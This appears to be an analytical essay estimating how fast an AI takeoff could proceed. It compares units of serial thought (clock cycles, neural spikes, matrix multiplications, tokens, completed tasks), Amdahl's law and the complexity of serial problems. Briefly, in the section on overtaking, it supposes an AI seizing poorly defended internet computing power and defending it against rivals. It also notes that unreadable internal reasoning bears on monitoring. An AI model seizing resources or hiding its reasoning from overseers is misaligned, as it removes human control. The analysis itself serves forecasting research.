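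Humans and AI systems already share the work of AI research, so the handover is at least beginning as Christiano described. It could still speed up abruptly later, as Yudkowsky stressed. If Christiano is right about the handover, governments would have some of the time that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* associates with a slow takeoff, in which people can test AI systems slightly below human level and see how the systems respond.

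### Would a faster AI overtake a slow one?

Yudkowsky dismissed takeoffs of more than a century because, he wrote, an AI that needs that long "will be trumped by one of a shorter timescale". This overtaking argument doesn't depend on the log-uniform prior, so it could hold even if the narrow-target argument fails.

A later AI finishes before the first if its delay plus its own takeoff time is less than the first one's takeoff time. Suppose the first AI needs 120 years to take off, and 30 years after it starts, another developer launches an AI that needs five. The second AI finishes in year 35, which is 85 years before the first. If the first takeoff lasts a century, a faster AI could start decades later and still finish first.

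But the AI that finished first in this example took five years, not a week. Overtaking is a reason to doubt only that the first AI to finish will have taken more than a century. It could have taken any shorter time, including one in the range that Yudkowsky called unlikely. People would also have watched a slowly improving AI for thirty years before the fast one appeared.

The claim also requires that a faster AI be possible, which depends on why the first one is slow. On the scale with ten tenfold ranges, each AI has a 30% chance of needing less than a week. If ten developers start at the same time and their results are independent, the chance that at least one AI needs less than a week is 97%. If all ten face the same obstacle and would take the same time, the chance is still 30%. Different designs make independent results more likely, but an obstacle that every design meets, such as a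 minimum generation time, would slow the rivals as well as the leader.

A faster AI must also get the chance to run. In an exchange about competition that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Shared standards and information leaks keep the gaps small because they let others copy the leader, while having only a few crucial design choices makes the gaps larger. Yudkowsky added that competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance, which supports the idea that some AI will be much faster than the first.

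He also raised the possibility that an AI that takes over the poorly defended computing power on the internet might then defend it against other AIs, which could make overtaking harder. A slow AI with a thirty-year lead could do the same, or it could buy, copy or even invent the faster design. If it invents the design, the faster AI is a product of the first one's self-improvement, and the takeoff has lasted 35 years, counted from the beginning.

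## Choosing what counts as one step of thought

A count of steps means little until the estimator defines a step. Yudkowsky's lower limit of 10^15 steps takes 5.8 days if each step is a cycle of a 2 GHz processor, but more than 400,000 years if each step is a token from a leading language model of 2026. The longer time doesn't imply a slow takeoff, because work that takes 10^15 cycles takes far fewer tokens.

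The choice matters because people rarely know both D and t for the same unit. Manufacturers publish clock speeds, but nobody knows how many cycles a scientific discovery takes. With a large unit, such as a finished piece of work, the number of steps is easier to guess, but the time per step varies much more. If an estimator could always convert D and t together, the choice would make no difference. For example, a model that writes 50 tokens per second on a 2 GHz chip spends 40 million cycles on each token, so a week of its work is 30 million tokens or 1.2 × 10^15 cycles. Multiplying either count by its time per step gives one week.

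### A clock cycle

A clock cycle has the same known length for every program on a given chip, so a count in cycles gives a firm minimum for a program's running time.

In his 2008 post on hard takeoff, Yudkowsky also used the cycle to compare computers with brains. He set 2 GHz processors against neurons that spike at most 100 times per second, a ratio of 20 million. He thought the computers of 2008 were very fast machines that nobody yet knew how to use for thinking, and that thought might speed up abruptly once somebody found out how.

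That expectation depends on a guess about the brain. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain does so much in parallel mostly to look up stored answers, because its neurons are too slow to compute them in time. If so, a midsize computer cluster could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power. A reader objected that the brain's parallel work is real processing, more like a graphics chip's. If the reader is right, a computer would have to do all that processing too, and would need many cycles for each neuron step unless its hardware were equally parallel.

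The main weakness of the cycle as a unit is that a processor does so little in one. Reading from the A100's L2 cache, which is larger and slower than L1, takes 200 to 350 cycles according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. If every step in a chain needs such a read, the chain runs at 4 to 7 million steps per second, and 10^15 steps take 4.5 to 8 years. That is within the range Yudkowsky called unlikely, even though the number of steps and the clock speed have not changed much.

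A commenter on the essay pointed out that the interval between a neuron's spikes doesn't match any useful piece of thinking either. The ratio of 20 million would still hold if chips needed about as many clock cycles for a thought as brains need spike intervals, but nobody has shown that they do.

### The work of one neural spike

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allowed for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They supposed that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike. At a billion operations per second, it would do the work of a million sequential spikes each second. A fast neuron fires 100 times per second, so the machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a human.

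The table shows how long human thinking would take at that ratio and at three others. It assumes a billion operations and 100 spikes per second throughout.

| Serial operations per spike | Speed relative to a human | A human week | Two human years | A human century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 0.06 seconds | 6.3 seconds | 5.3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 minute | 1.8 hours | 3.7 days |
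| 1 million | 10 | 17 hours | 73 days | 10 years |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 week | 2 years | 100 years |

In a real week, an AI at the 10,000-fold ratio would get through about 190 years of human thought. The spike is useful as a unit mainly because it lets an estimator express serial depth in years of human thinking, for which history provides at least some examples, while it provides none for cycles.

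Yudkowsky and Soares chose the figure of 1,000 as an allowance and didn't derive it from a measurement. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, explains the figure, starting with a very simple model in which each neuron is either firing or not. Transistors could store which neurons are firing, and fixed circuits could compute which ones fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed. But it would probably be too crude to do what a brain does, because spikes differ in how they rise and fall. It also couldn't learn, because its rules are fixed.

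They then suppose that hundreds of transistors represent one neuron's state and must switch 1,000 times in series during each spike. This would allow for a pulse whose strength changes through 999 interactions along its path, each affecting the next. They call these assumptions "very generous".

The allowance covers the signal that a spike passes on, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that computation would take. They would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand transistor flips in series, since biological computation tends to be parallel. They offer the comparison as a lower bound on what physics permits, so it doesn't show how fast any existing AI thinks.

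The brain's side of the ratio is uncertain too. A neuron that fires at most 100 times per second may still pass on a signal in much less than a hundredth of a second, and this delay determines the speed of a serial chain. A commenter on Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips, put the brain's effective clock at about 1,000 Hz. That would cut the 10,000-fold figure to 1,000, and a human century would take 37 days instead of 3.7. The brain also does a great deal of work in parallel during each neuron step, which is how it can do a split-second task in fewer than 100 steps, a limit known in neuroscience as the hundred-step rule.

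### Are 1,000 operations enough?

Some readers of the book attacked the comparison online, and one called it an egregious error. The AI safety researcher Max Harms then asked the critics what was wrong with it. He thought they had confused total work with serial work. A more realistic model of a neuron needs more operations, but many of them can run in parallel. He also thought the book had left out the time needed to move information, which may be the tighter limit. He expected machines to be faster at this too, because nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second and wires carry them at more than half the speed of light.

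One participant thought 1,000 was far too low and would not rule out billions. A neuron has about 1,000 synapses, the connections through which it receives signals, and each needs at least one arithmetic operation per spike. Each arithmetic operation takes many transistor switchings. Harms replied that this count includes operations that can run in parallel.

The arithmetic supports Harms for a simple neuron that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. A circuit with enough multipliers can do all 1,000 multiplications at once. It can then add the results in pairs, which leaves 500 sums, then 250, and a single total after ten rounds. Another participant put a multiplication at around eight cycles. If an addition takes as long, one multiplication followed by ten rounds of addition takes about 88 cycles. Real neurons may do something more complicated, but the allowance leaves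 room for a chain about ten times as long.

A further objection was that an H100 chip would need about a millisecond, or a million cycles, to run one step of a network of 7,000 neurons that all connect to one another. That is a thousand times the book's allowance. But the objection overstates the work by a factor of 7,000, because the objector treated the step as a multiplication of two matrices, tables of numbers with 7,000 rows and columns. The step multiplies only one such table, which holds the connections, by a list of the 7,000 neurons' activities. This takes about 100 million arithmetic operations instead of 700 billion.

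Today's AI chips are still too slow to meet the allowance. According to Erdil, an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds to do any matrix multiplication, which is about 6,300 cycles. If each step of the network took one matrix multiplication, the chip could run the network at most 2,200 times faster than neurons that fire 100 times per second. A purpose-built circuit might be faster, but the book's phrase "modern hardware" is fair only if it refers to transistors and not to the chips that run today's AI.

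Another participant, who writes as Max H, defended the 10,000-fold figure with a different argument, which he had already made in a comment on Erdil's essay. He compared the power that processors and brains use per unit of volume, or their power density. A desktop processor uses about 100 watts per square centimetre. If its active layer is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 for the brain. Below about 5 GHz, chip designers can usually make the clock faster by using more power. Max H concluded that silicon could run the brain's computations many times faster, because the brain's power density is so far below what is physically possible.

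His numbers give a ratio of 100,000, though in the later exchange he put it at roughly 10,000. Part of the difference in density is wasted energy. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 700 watts to do about as many operations per second as a brain does on 20, or 35 times the energy per operation. Dividing 100,000 by 35 leaves nearly 3,000 times as many operations per cubic centimetre as in a brain. This still measures throughput, so the argument is good evidence that thinking can be faster than it is in brains, but it can't confirm a particular serial speed.

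It did persuade one critic, who had called the claim about thinking speed "utterly false", to withdraw the objection. Others still thought 1,000 was too low. The participants agreed more than their tone suggested, since most of those who doubted the transistor comparison still expected AI to think faster than humans.

### A matrix multiplication

Erdil wrote his essay in January 2024 to answer the comparison of chip clock speeds with the speed of neurons. He proposed looking at the operations that take up an AI chip's time. A language model passes its input through many layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplying large matrices. He did his calculation for the A100 chip.

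1. A matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, because of the delays in reading memory and starting the operation.
2. One that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
3. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in a row, so a token needs 200 multiplications in sequence.
4. A token therefore takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, and the model can write 50 tokens per second.

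A chip that takes 100 microseconds per multiplication completes 10^4 dependent multiplications per second. A chain of 10^15 would take about 3,200 years, and a chain of 10^19 about 32 million years. Keeping Yudkowsky's counts but changing the step from a cycle to a multiplication therefore turns his week into thousands of years or more.

This unit includes the delays that a clock speed leaves out, and it matches the structure of current models. But it also hides parallel work. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second can fit up to 10^11 of them into 100 microseconds, and all of them count as one step. Nobody could say how many steps a discovery needs without knowing the size of the matrices.

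The number of steps per token also depends on the model's design. Erdil assumed that the model runs two parts of each layer in parallel, which roughly halves the number of serial operations. Without this parallelism, the model would generate about 25 tokens per second.

His 20 milliseconds was the limit for using the chip efficiently. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow 1,100 tokens per second. Running at that speed would waste most of the chip's capacity, and a large model would also need time to move data between chips. Still, part of the gap between 50 tokens per second and much higher speeds is a matter of cost. How far latency could fall depends on which hardware limit is reached first.

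Erdil's conclusion was stronger than his latency figures support. He wrote that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than humans. He based this on total work, estimating that the brain's 10^15 operations per second could supply the arithmetic for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But those operations are spread over billions of slow neurons. If each of the 200 dependent multiplications took one neuron step of 10 milliseconds, the brain would need two seconds per token. It would have enough throughput to write thousands of tokens in parallel, but it would write a single text a hundred times more slowly than the A100.

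### A token

A token is the most convenient step for present language models, because anyone who can use a model can time it. The testing company Artificial Analysis times models every six hours. Since November 2026 it has counted all output tokens, including those written while reasoning, and divided them by the time from the request to the last token, excluding the time tools take to run. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* also says that the company tests under load, so the results reflect ordinary service rather than a model's fastest possible speed.

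The leading general models still run at close to Erdil's 50 tokens per second. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* listed 66 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 69 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both at their highest reasoning effort. Those figures used an older method that left out the wait for the first token.

Specialised chips are much faster. Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, which can keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in memory on the chip. The company's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* lists 1,748 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. The cloud company Gimlet hopes to reach 3,000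 tokens per second with Cerebras chips, according to *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026).

The table converts these speeds into the longest chain of tokens that fits into each period.

| System | Tokens per second | One week | Two years | One century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for an A100 (2024) | 50 | 3.0 × 10^7 | 3.2 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 4.0 × 10^7 | 4.2 × 10^9 | 2.1 × 10^11 |
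| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 4.2 × 10^7 | 4.4 × 10^9 | 2.2 × 10^11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | 4.5 × 10^8 | 4.7 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^12 |
| gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras chips | 1,748 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 5.5 × 10^12 |
| Gimlet's goal | 3,000 | 1.8 × 10^9 | 1.9 × 10^11 | 9.5 × 10^12 |

The fastest of these systems measured would need about 18,000 years to write 10^15 tokens in sequence. If a takeoff required a chain that long, present methods could not produce it on any time scale that matters to people. But Claude Fable 5.1 can write 42 million consecutive tokens in a week, as many as in 420 books of 100,000 tokens each, and it is far from obvious that a takeoff needs a longer chain than that.

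However, a token can be anything from a comma to the idea that solves the problem. A larger model also does more computation per token than a smaller one, so it can accomplish more in a chain of the same length.

A token doesn't always correspond to one pass through the model, either. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. If the guesses are right, one pass of the large model yields several tokens. Predictable text is therefore generated faster than surprising text, which is why Artificial Analysis tests with varied prompts. A speed measured on routine text may overstate how fast a model generates tokens when doing original research.

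A model can read many tokens of a prompt at once because they all exist already, but it must write its answer in order. *Cerebras Launches Disaggregated Inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a system that uses graphics chips for reading and wafer-sized chips for writing. The system produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same writing speed, so it improves only throughput.

### Why tokens per second is not a ratio of thinking speeds

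To say how many times faster than a person an AI thinks, we need to know how many tokens per second a person thinks. Nobody has measured this, and guesses differ enormously. Erdil, in a reply to a comment, put fast typing at about one word per second and 50 tokens at about 20 words. A fast typist would then produce about 2.5 tokens per second, and a model that writes 69 tokens per second would be about 28 times faster. A participant in the Harms discussion took the scenario *AI 2027* to imply about ten tokens per second for a human brain, which would make the model seven times faster than a person. Erdil's estimate from total operations was 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, which would make the model 14 to 145 times slower.

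Typing speed is a poor guide to the speed of thought because people never write down much of what they think. The estimate from total operations treats parallel work as if it were sequential. The middle figure may be more accurate, but no experiment supports it. Anyone who multiplies a token speed by an assumed human rate should state that rate, because it can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

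The other difficulty is that writing more tokens per second isn't faster thinking, in any useful sense, if the answers are wrong. A smaller model usually writes faster because it does less computation for each token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* listed Claude Sonnet 5 at 79 tokens per second, with a score of 38 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. GPT-6 Astra wrote 52 tokens per second and scored 53. At 1,748 tokens per second, gpt-oss-120b scored only 12.

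Measured speeds in the comparison can also drift. The same setting of GPT-6 Astra wrote 52 tokens per second in one snapshot and 66 in another, so a difference of that size between two models is weak evidence that one is faster.

The ratio of two token speeds is a fair measure of relative thinking speed when the model stays the same. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed. The fast mode would write about 132 tokens per second, so the same model would reach the same idea about 2.5 times sooner. This is the comparison that matters for t, because it measures how much faster a given AI could think on better hardware and doesn't depend on how fast people think.

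### A completed task

A commenter on Erdil's essay suggested comparing only the time that humans and AI take on problems both can solve. The commenter thought the models of early 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than humans by that measure. Erdil accepted that a machine can be faster at a range of tasks, but objected to calling this faster thinking, because by that standard a calculator would think faster than GPT-4.

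The completed task has a clear advantage as a unit for estimating a takeoff, because the AI must produce something. The time per task depends on how many tokens the model writes and which tools it uses, as well as on its speed. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested AI models on office projects such as financial models and board presentations. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens per second, which takes a little over 25 minutes. Its tools ran for another 3.1 minutes, bringing the total to about 28.5 minutes.

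Suppose the same model wrote ten times faster while its tools stayed as slow. The writing would take 2.5 minutes and the whole task 5.6 minutes, so the task would go only five times faster. Even with infinitely fast writing, it would go only about nine times faster.

Cerebras found a similar difference between how fast a model writes and how fast it finishes a task. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's chips writes 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5. Yet it finished the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, only seven times faster, in 11 hours and 11 minutes against 78 hours and 27 minutes. The two models may also have written different amounts per question. In a test on professional work, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times faster on Cerebras chips than on ordinary hardware.

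The time a task takes also depends on how long the operator lets the model reason. Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic*, from November 2026, gives these results for Claude Fable 5.2. The times cover only the model's own output. The last three columns show how many such tasks it could do one after another.

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Minutes per task | One week | Two years | One century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
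| Low | 54 | 5.5 | 1,800 | 190,000 | 9.6 million |
| High | 62 | 15.1 | 670 | 70,000 | 3.5 million |
| Maximum | 65 | 41.8 | 240 | 25,000 | 1.3 million |

Maximum effort takes nearly eight times as long as low effort and adds 11 points. But a faster model can still score higher. The previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, scored only 50 points at its best setting, where it took 19.2 minutes per task. The new version scored higher at low effort in less than a third of the time. A single release can thus shorten the average task by more than all the gains in clock speed since 2008. An estimator who counts in tasks must allow t to fall during the takeoff, perhaps repeatedly.

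The size of a task is the main uncertainty. The Index averages several kinds of work, so it is a poor guide to how long a new training method or a chip design would take. A week at maximum effort fits 240 tasks in a row, but some of them may not depend on one another and could run in parallel on other machines. A model can also fail a task, and a failed task may take as long as a successful one without making progress toward the result.

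These are large gaps, but they concern things that researchers can study. The following table puts the five units side by side.

| One step | Time per step | Steps in a week | Time for 10^15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycle at 2 GHz | 0.5 nanoseconds | 1.2 × 10^15 | 5.8 days |
| Work of one spike (1,000 operations at 1 GHz) | 1 microsecond | 6.0 × 10^11 | 32 years |
| Efficient matrix multiplication on an A100 | 100 microseconds | 6.0 × 10^9 | 3,200 years |
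| Token from Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 milliseconds | 4.2 × 10^7 | 460,000 years |
| Index task by Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort | 41.8 minutes | 240 | 80 billion years |

The last entry is about six times the age of the universe, and no one would propose that a takeoff needs 10^15 completed tasks. The same number sounds reasonable in cycles only because nobody has a sense of how much a cycle achieves. By listing the experiments and design changes that would have to build on one another, an AI researcher can at least begin to judge whether 240 tasks in a row could take an AI from human ability to far beyond it.

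## Estimating how many steps must follow one another

Nobody has measured the serial depth (D) of a takeoff. In his 2008 argument, Yudkowsky gave only a range, and he expected the true value to fall outside it. Neuroscience and computer science offer evidence about D for short, well-defined tasks. The history of research is closer to what an AI would do during a takeoff, but its steps are much harder to count.

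### The hundred-step rule

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard proposed the hundred-step rule in 1982. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a brain process that finishes within about a second can contain at most about a hundred neural steps in sequence. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* gives two examples of tasks people can do in about half a second: naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun.

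Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used the rule to argue that the brain does not work like a conventional computer, which carries out one instruction after another. Such a computer built from neurons would be far too slow. The brain can work in so few steps because it does a lot in each one. By Feldman's figures, it has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 connections each, so a hundred steps could involve up to 10^17 signals, though most connections are idle at any moment.

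We can convert these neuron steps into arithmetic steps using the simple neuron described earlier, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results in pairs and compares the sum with a threshold. With 10^4 inputs, each neuron step requires one round of multiplication, 14 rounds of addition and one comparison, or 16 arithmetic steps in sequence. A hundred neuron steps in sequence therefore require 1,600 arithmetic steps in sequence.

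The rule allows more than a hundred steps for longer thoughts. At a hundred steps per second, a person can go through 6,000 steps in a minute and 360,000 in an hour. Anything a person works out alone in a 2,000-hour working year therefore has a depth of at most 720 million neuron steps.

These counts leave out the work that prepared the brain for the task. A person can name a picture of a horse in half a second only because of connections that formed over years of seeing and talking. In a takeoff, an AI would have to acquire new abilities as well as use them, and D includes both.

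As with the other units, the count depends on how much one step does, an objection the philosopher Ron Mallon raises in his lecture notes. He adds that a program that manipulates symbols could also run in parallel, so the rule doesn't show that the brain must work like a neural network. In a related reply, which Chater and Oaksford discuss, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought the limit constrained only how the brain implements its way of thinking. A different machine might need far more than a hundred steps for the same judgement, or fewer.

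### Amdahl's law

Naming a picture takes few steps because the work divides well among neurons. Many jobs divide only in part. Amdahl's law gives the most that extra processors can speed up such a job:

S = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

where S is the speed-up, N is the number of processors, and s is the share of the work that must run serially, measured by the time it takes on one processor.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor and 5% of it is serial. The other 95 hours can be divided among more processors, but the job will still take at least five hours.

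| Processors | Serial part | Parallel part | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 95 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 5 hours | 9.5 hours | 14.5 hours | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 57 minutes | 5.95 hours | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 5.7 minutes | 5.1 hours | 19.6 |
| 1 million | 5 hours | 0.3 seconds | 5 hours | just under 20 |

No number of processors can make this job more than 20 times faster. The limit is 1/s, so it rises to 100 if 1% of the work is serial and to 1,000 if 0.1% is. The claim that nearly all AI research can run in parallel is therefore too imprecise to determine how much a million AI researchers would speed it up.

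The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the parallel part divides perfectly and that dividing it takes no extra time. But it also assumes a fixed job, which can make it pessimistic. People who get more processors often take on a bigger job, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid, and the serial share of the bigger job may be smaller. An AI might also find a different method with a shorter chain of sequential steps.

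### Problems that resist parallel computing

Whether a better method could remove the serial part is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computing a problem requires. For example, half a million people could add up a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, as the simple neuron does. One person with a calculator would do the additions one after another, because each uses the running total. With enough people, doubling the list adds only one round.

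Computer scientists place problems like this in a class called TC, also known as NC. A problem is in TC if it can be solved in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size itself. TC lies inside P, the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it isn't.

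The problems in P that seem hardest to solve in parallel are called P-complete. A fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P, because every problem in P can be translated into it. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given network of logic gates from given inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, because each gate depends on the outputs of earlier ones, and nobody knows a general way to evaluate later gates without waiting for the earlier ones.

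Very simple rules can produce this kind of dependence. Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules cover every case. Yet Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, and predicting a cell many rows later is P-complete.

Liu and colleagues extend this idea to machine learning with their serial scaling hypothesis. They propose that progress on many important problems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computing. Their examples include simulating many interacting bodies, making decisions that depend on earlier ones, and answering mathematical questions. Even a grade-school word problem resembles a circuit, since each quantity in the solution depends on quantities that the solver has already worked out.

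The hypothesis rests on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems in P are outside TC. It also concerns the worst cases, and as the Sudoku example showed, typical cases may parallelise well or have good approximate answers. Liu and colleagues add that for problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle may be the amount of computing rather than its depth. The search for a mathematical proof can be like this, because a thousand processors can try a thousand approaches at once, even if each approach is a serial chain.

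The classes also describe how the number of steps grows, but estimating D requires the number itself. An inherently serial problem can still be solved quickly. A processor that computed one row of Rule 110 every microsecond would finish a million rows in a second and 6 × 10^11 in a week. So even if AI research is inherently serial in the technical sense, a takeoff could be fast if the chain of steps is short enough.

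### Serial depth in language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the whole text so far in a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass has the same depth however hard the question is. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that in one pass, a transformer of fixed size and precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC that needs a constant number of rounds. Under the usual assumptions, that excludes inherently serial problems.

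Written reasoning removes this limit because the model can use each token it writes as input for the next pass. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 96-layer model and a text of 32,768 tokens. During training, the model processes the whole text at once in 96 sequential steps. To write a text of that length, it needs 96 steps for every token, or 3,145,728 in total. If the reasoning can grow with the problem, a transformer can in principle solve every problem in P.

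Diffusion models also work in many rounds, starting from noise and refining it into an image or a text. Liu and colleagues proved that a diffusion model with a TC⁰ network inside it can still solve only TC⁰ problems, so the rounds do not add depth in the same way. The proof uses an earlier result that the error shrinks in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of rounds and d measures the complexity of the output. If d is fixed, a fixed number of rounds, each of fixed depth, brings the model close enough to its final answer, so the total depth needed stays fixed no matter how long the input is.

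The theorem assumes a well-trained model, and it may not hold if the output grows with the problem. Experiments so far are consistent with it. In one that Liu and colleagues cite, a language model performed about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

Other experiments in the paper compare depth and width. On four mathematics tests, models that wrote longer reasoning did better than models that used the same number of tokens to write several shorter answers and take a majority vote. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a network with eight layers did better than one with four layers that were 16 times as wide. These results show that extra depth is useful, but majority voting is a weak way to use parallel computing because the answers can't build on one another.

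An estimate of D depends on the depth of each pass as well as the number of passes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* calculates the depth of a pass by breaking the network down into operations on at most two numbers and finding the longest path from input to output. This gives at most 4,490 steps per token for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a figure of 21,235 for a later model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. These are upper bounds because there might be a way to arrange the same calculation with fewer sequential steps.

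In the simple neuron model, a half-second human judgement had a depth of about 1,600, so a single pass through even the smallest of these language models may be deeper. If Claude Fable 5.1 had the same depth per token as Gemma 4 26B A4B, its 42 million tokens in a week would contain about 9 × 10^11 dependent arithmetic steps. A 2 GHz processor runs about 1,300 cycles for each of these steps, because a chip spends many cycles moving data and doing parallel work that doesn't fit into one cycle.

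Depth per pass has changed little while models have become much more capable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that this depth has grown slowly across openly available models, roughly in line with the number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Any large increase in serial depth since GPT-4 must therefore have come mainly from longer chains of tokens.

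Some proposed designs would let a model pass its internal state, and not only text, from one step to the next. Sheffield and colleagues expect that such designs could greatly increase the amount of sequential reasoning that people can't read. This matters for monitoring AI, but D includes a step whether or not people can read it.

### Research as a chain of discoveries

A takeoff would consist mostly of research, and nobody can map out which steps in a research field depend on which others. In 2013, Yudkowsky used the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that must happen one after another. For example, someone had to discover electricity and pass on the knowledge before anyone could invent the transistor. He thought the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is a long series of discoveries that people could not easily have made in parallel.

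Part of his evidence was that Intel had not doubled its number of researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. He inferred that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that depend on earlier ones. If all the discoveries were already within reach, twice as many researchers could find them in half the time.

Cost is another possible explanation. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so doubling the research staff would have raised that to roughly a third, and the company might not have earned enough from faster progress to pay for it. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft of Yudkowsky's paper, suggested that Intel may also wait because it builds on discoveries made elsewhere. In that case, some of the steps that must follow one another happen outside the company.

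Yudkowsky's other example was a chess game that the world champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, although Yudkowsky estimated that the team had about 10^18 synapses to his 10^14.

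Yudkowsky noted in a later correction that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, while the team had no access to his thinking. He wrote that this substantially weakened the evidence.

Even without that problem, the game would be poor evidence about serial depth. Both sides had the same four months, and most of the voters were much weaker players than Kasparov. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, so the extra people helped. Yudkowsky himself attributed the result mainly to the difficulty of sharing thoughts. A player who had analysed a position could not copy that understanding to a hundred teammates, whereas an AI might be able to.

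He made a similar judgement about science as a whole. The number of scientists had grown enormously, but he saw no more real change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. This could mean that discoveries form a long serial chain, or that the remaining problems are harder. Yudkowsky thought the most plausible explanations were faults in how people organise science, which a single AI spread over more hardware might not share. If he was right, the failure of scientific progress to speed up is weak evidence of how many serial steps research needs.

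### An upper limit from the history of AI

The time that past research took puts an upper limit on its depth. Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years is 2.2 × 10^9 seconds, so at a hundred neuron steps per second, the longest chain of human thought from that workshop to the models of 2026 has at most 2.2 × 10^11 steps. This limit holds even if the chain passed through many people.

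The next table converts this limit into processor operations, using different guesses for how many serial operations one neural spike requires. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed 1,000.

| Serial operations per spike | Operations in the chain | Time at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 31 hours |
| 1 million | 2.2 × 10^17 | 3.5 years |
| 10 million | 2.2 × 10^18 | 35 years |

The top row is below Yudkowsky's lower limit of 10^15 operations, and the other two are inside the range he considered unlikely. So the history of AI research fits either a takeoff of under a week or one of several years, depending on how many operations replace a spike.

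Counting tokens gives a similar range. If people think at ten tokens per second, which is only a guess, seventy years contain 2.2 × 10^10 tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 would need ten years to write that many in sequence at 69 tokens per second. A model writing 750 tokens per second would need 11 months.

The real chain was probably much shorter than seventy years of continuous thought. Researchers slept, followed ideas that failed, and waited for faster computers. If the thinking took place only during working hours, at 2,000 hours a year, the ten years would fall to 2.3 years and the 11 months to 11 weeks. But if neurons pass on signals ten times faster than they fire, the number of neuron steps could be ten times higher.

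This limit applies to repeating the progress of the past seventy years with the same number of people working in parallel. A takeoff goes beyond human ability, and nobody knows whether the discoveries it needs form a longer or shorter chain. The limit also covers only human thinking, so the computer experiments in the chain count as waiting time.

### Penalties for parallel researchers

Economists rarely try to count the chain. They estimate instead how much faster a field advances when more people join it. A common formula is

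speed-up = N^λ

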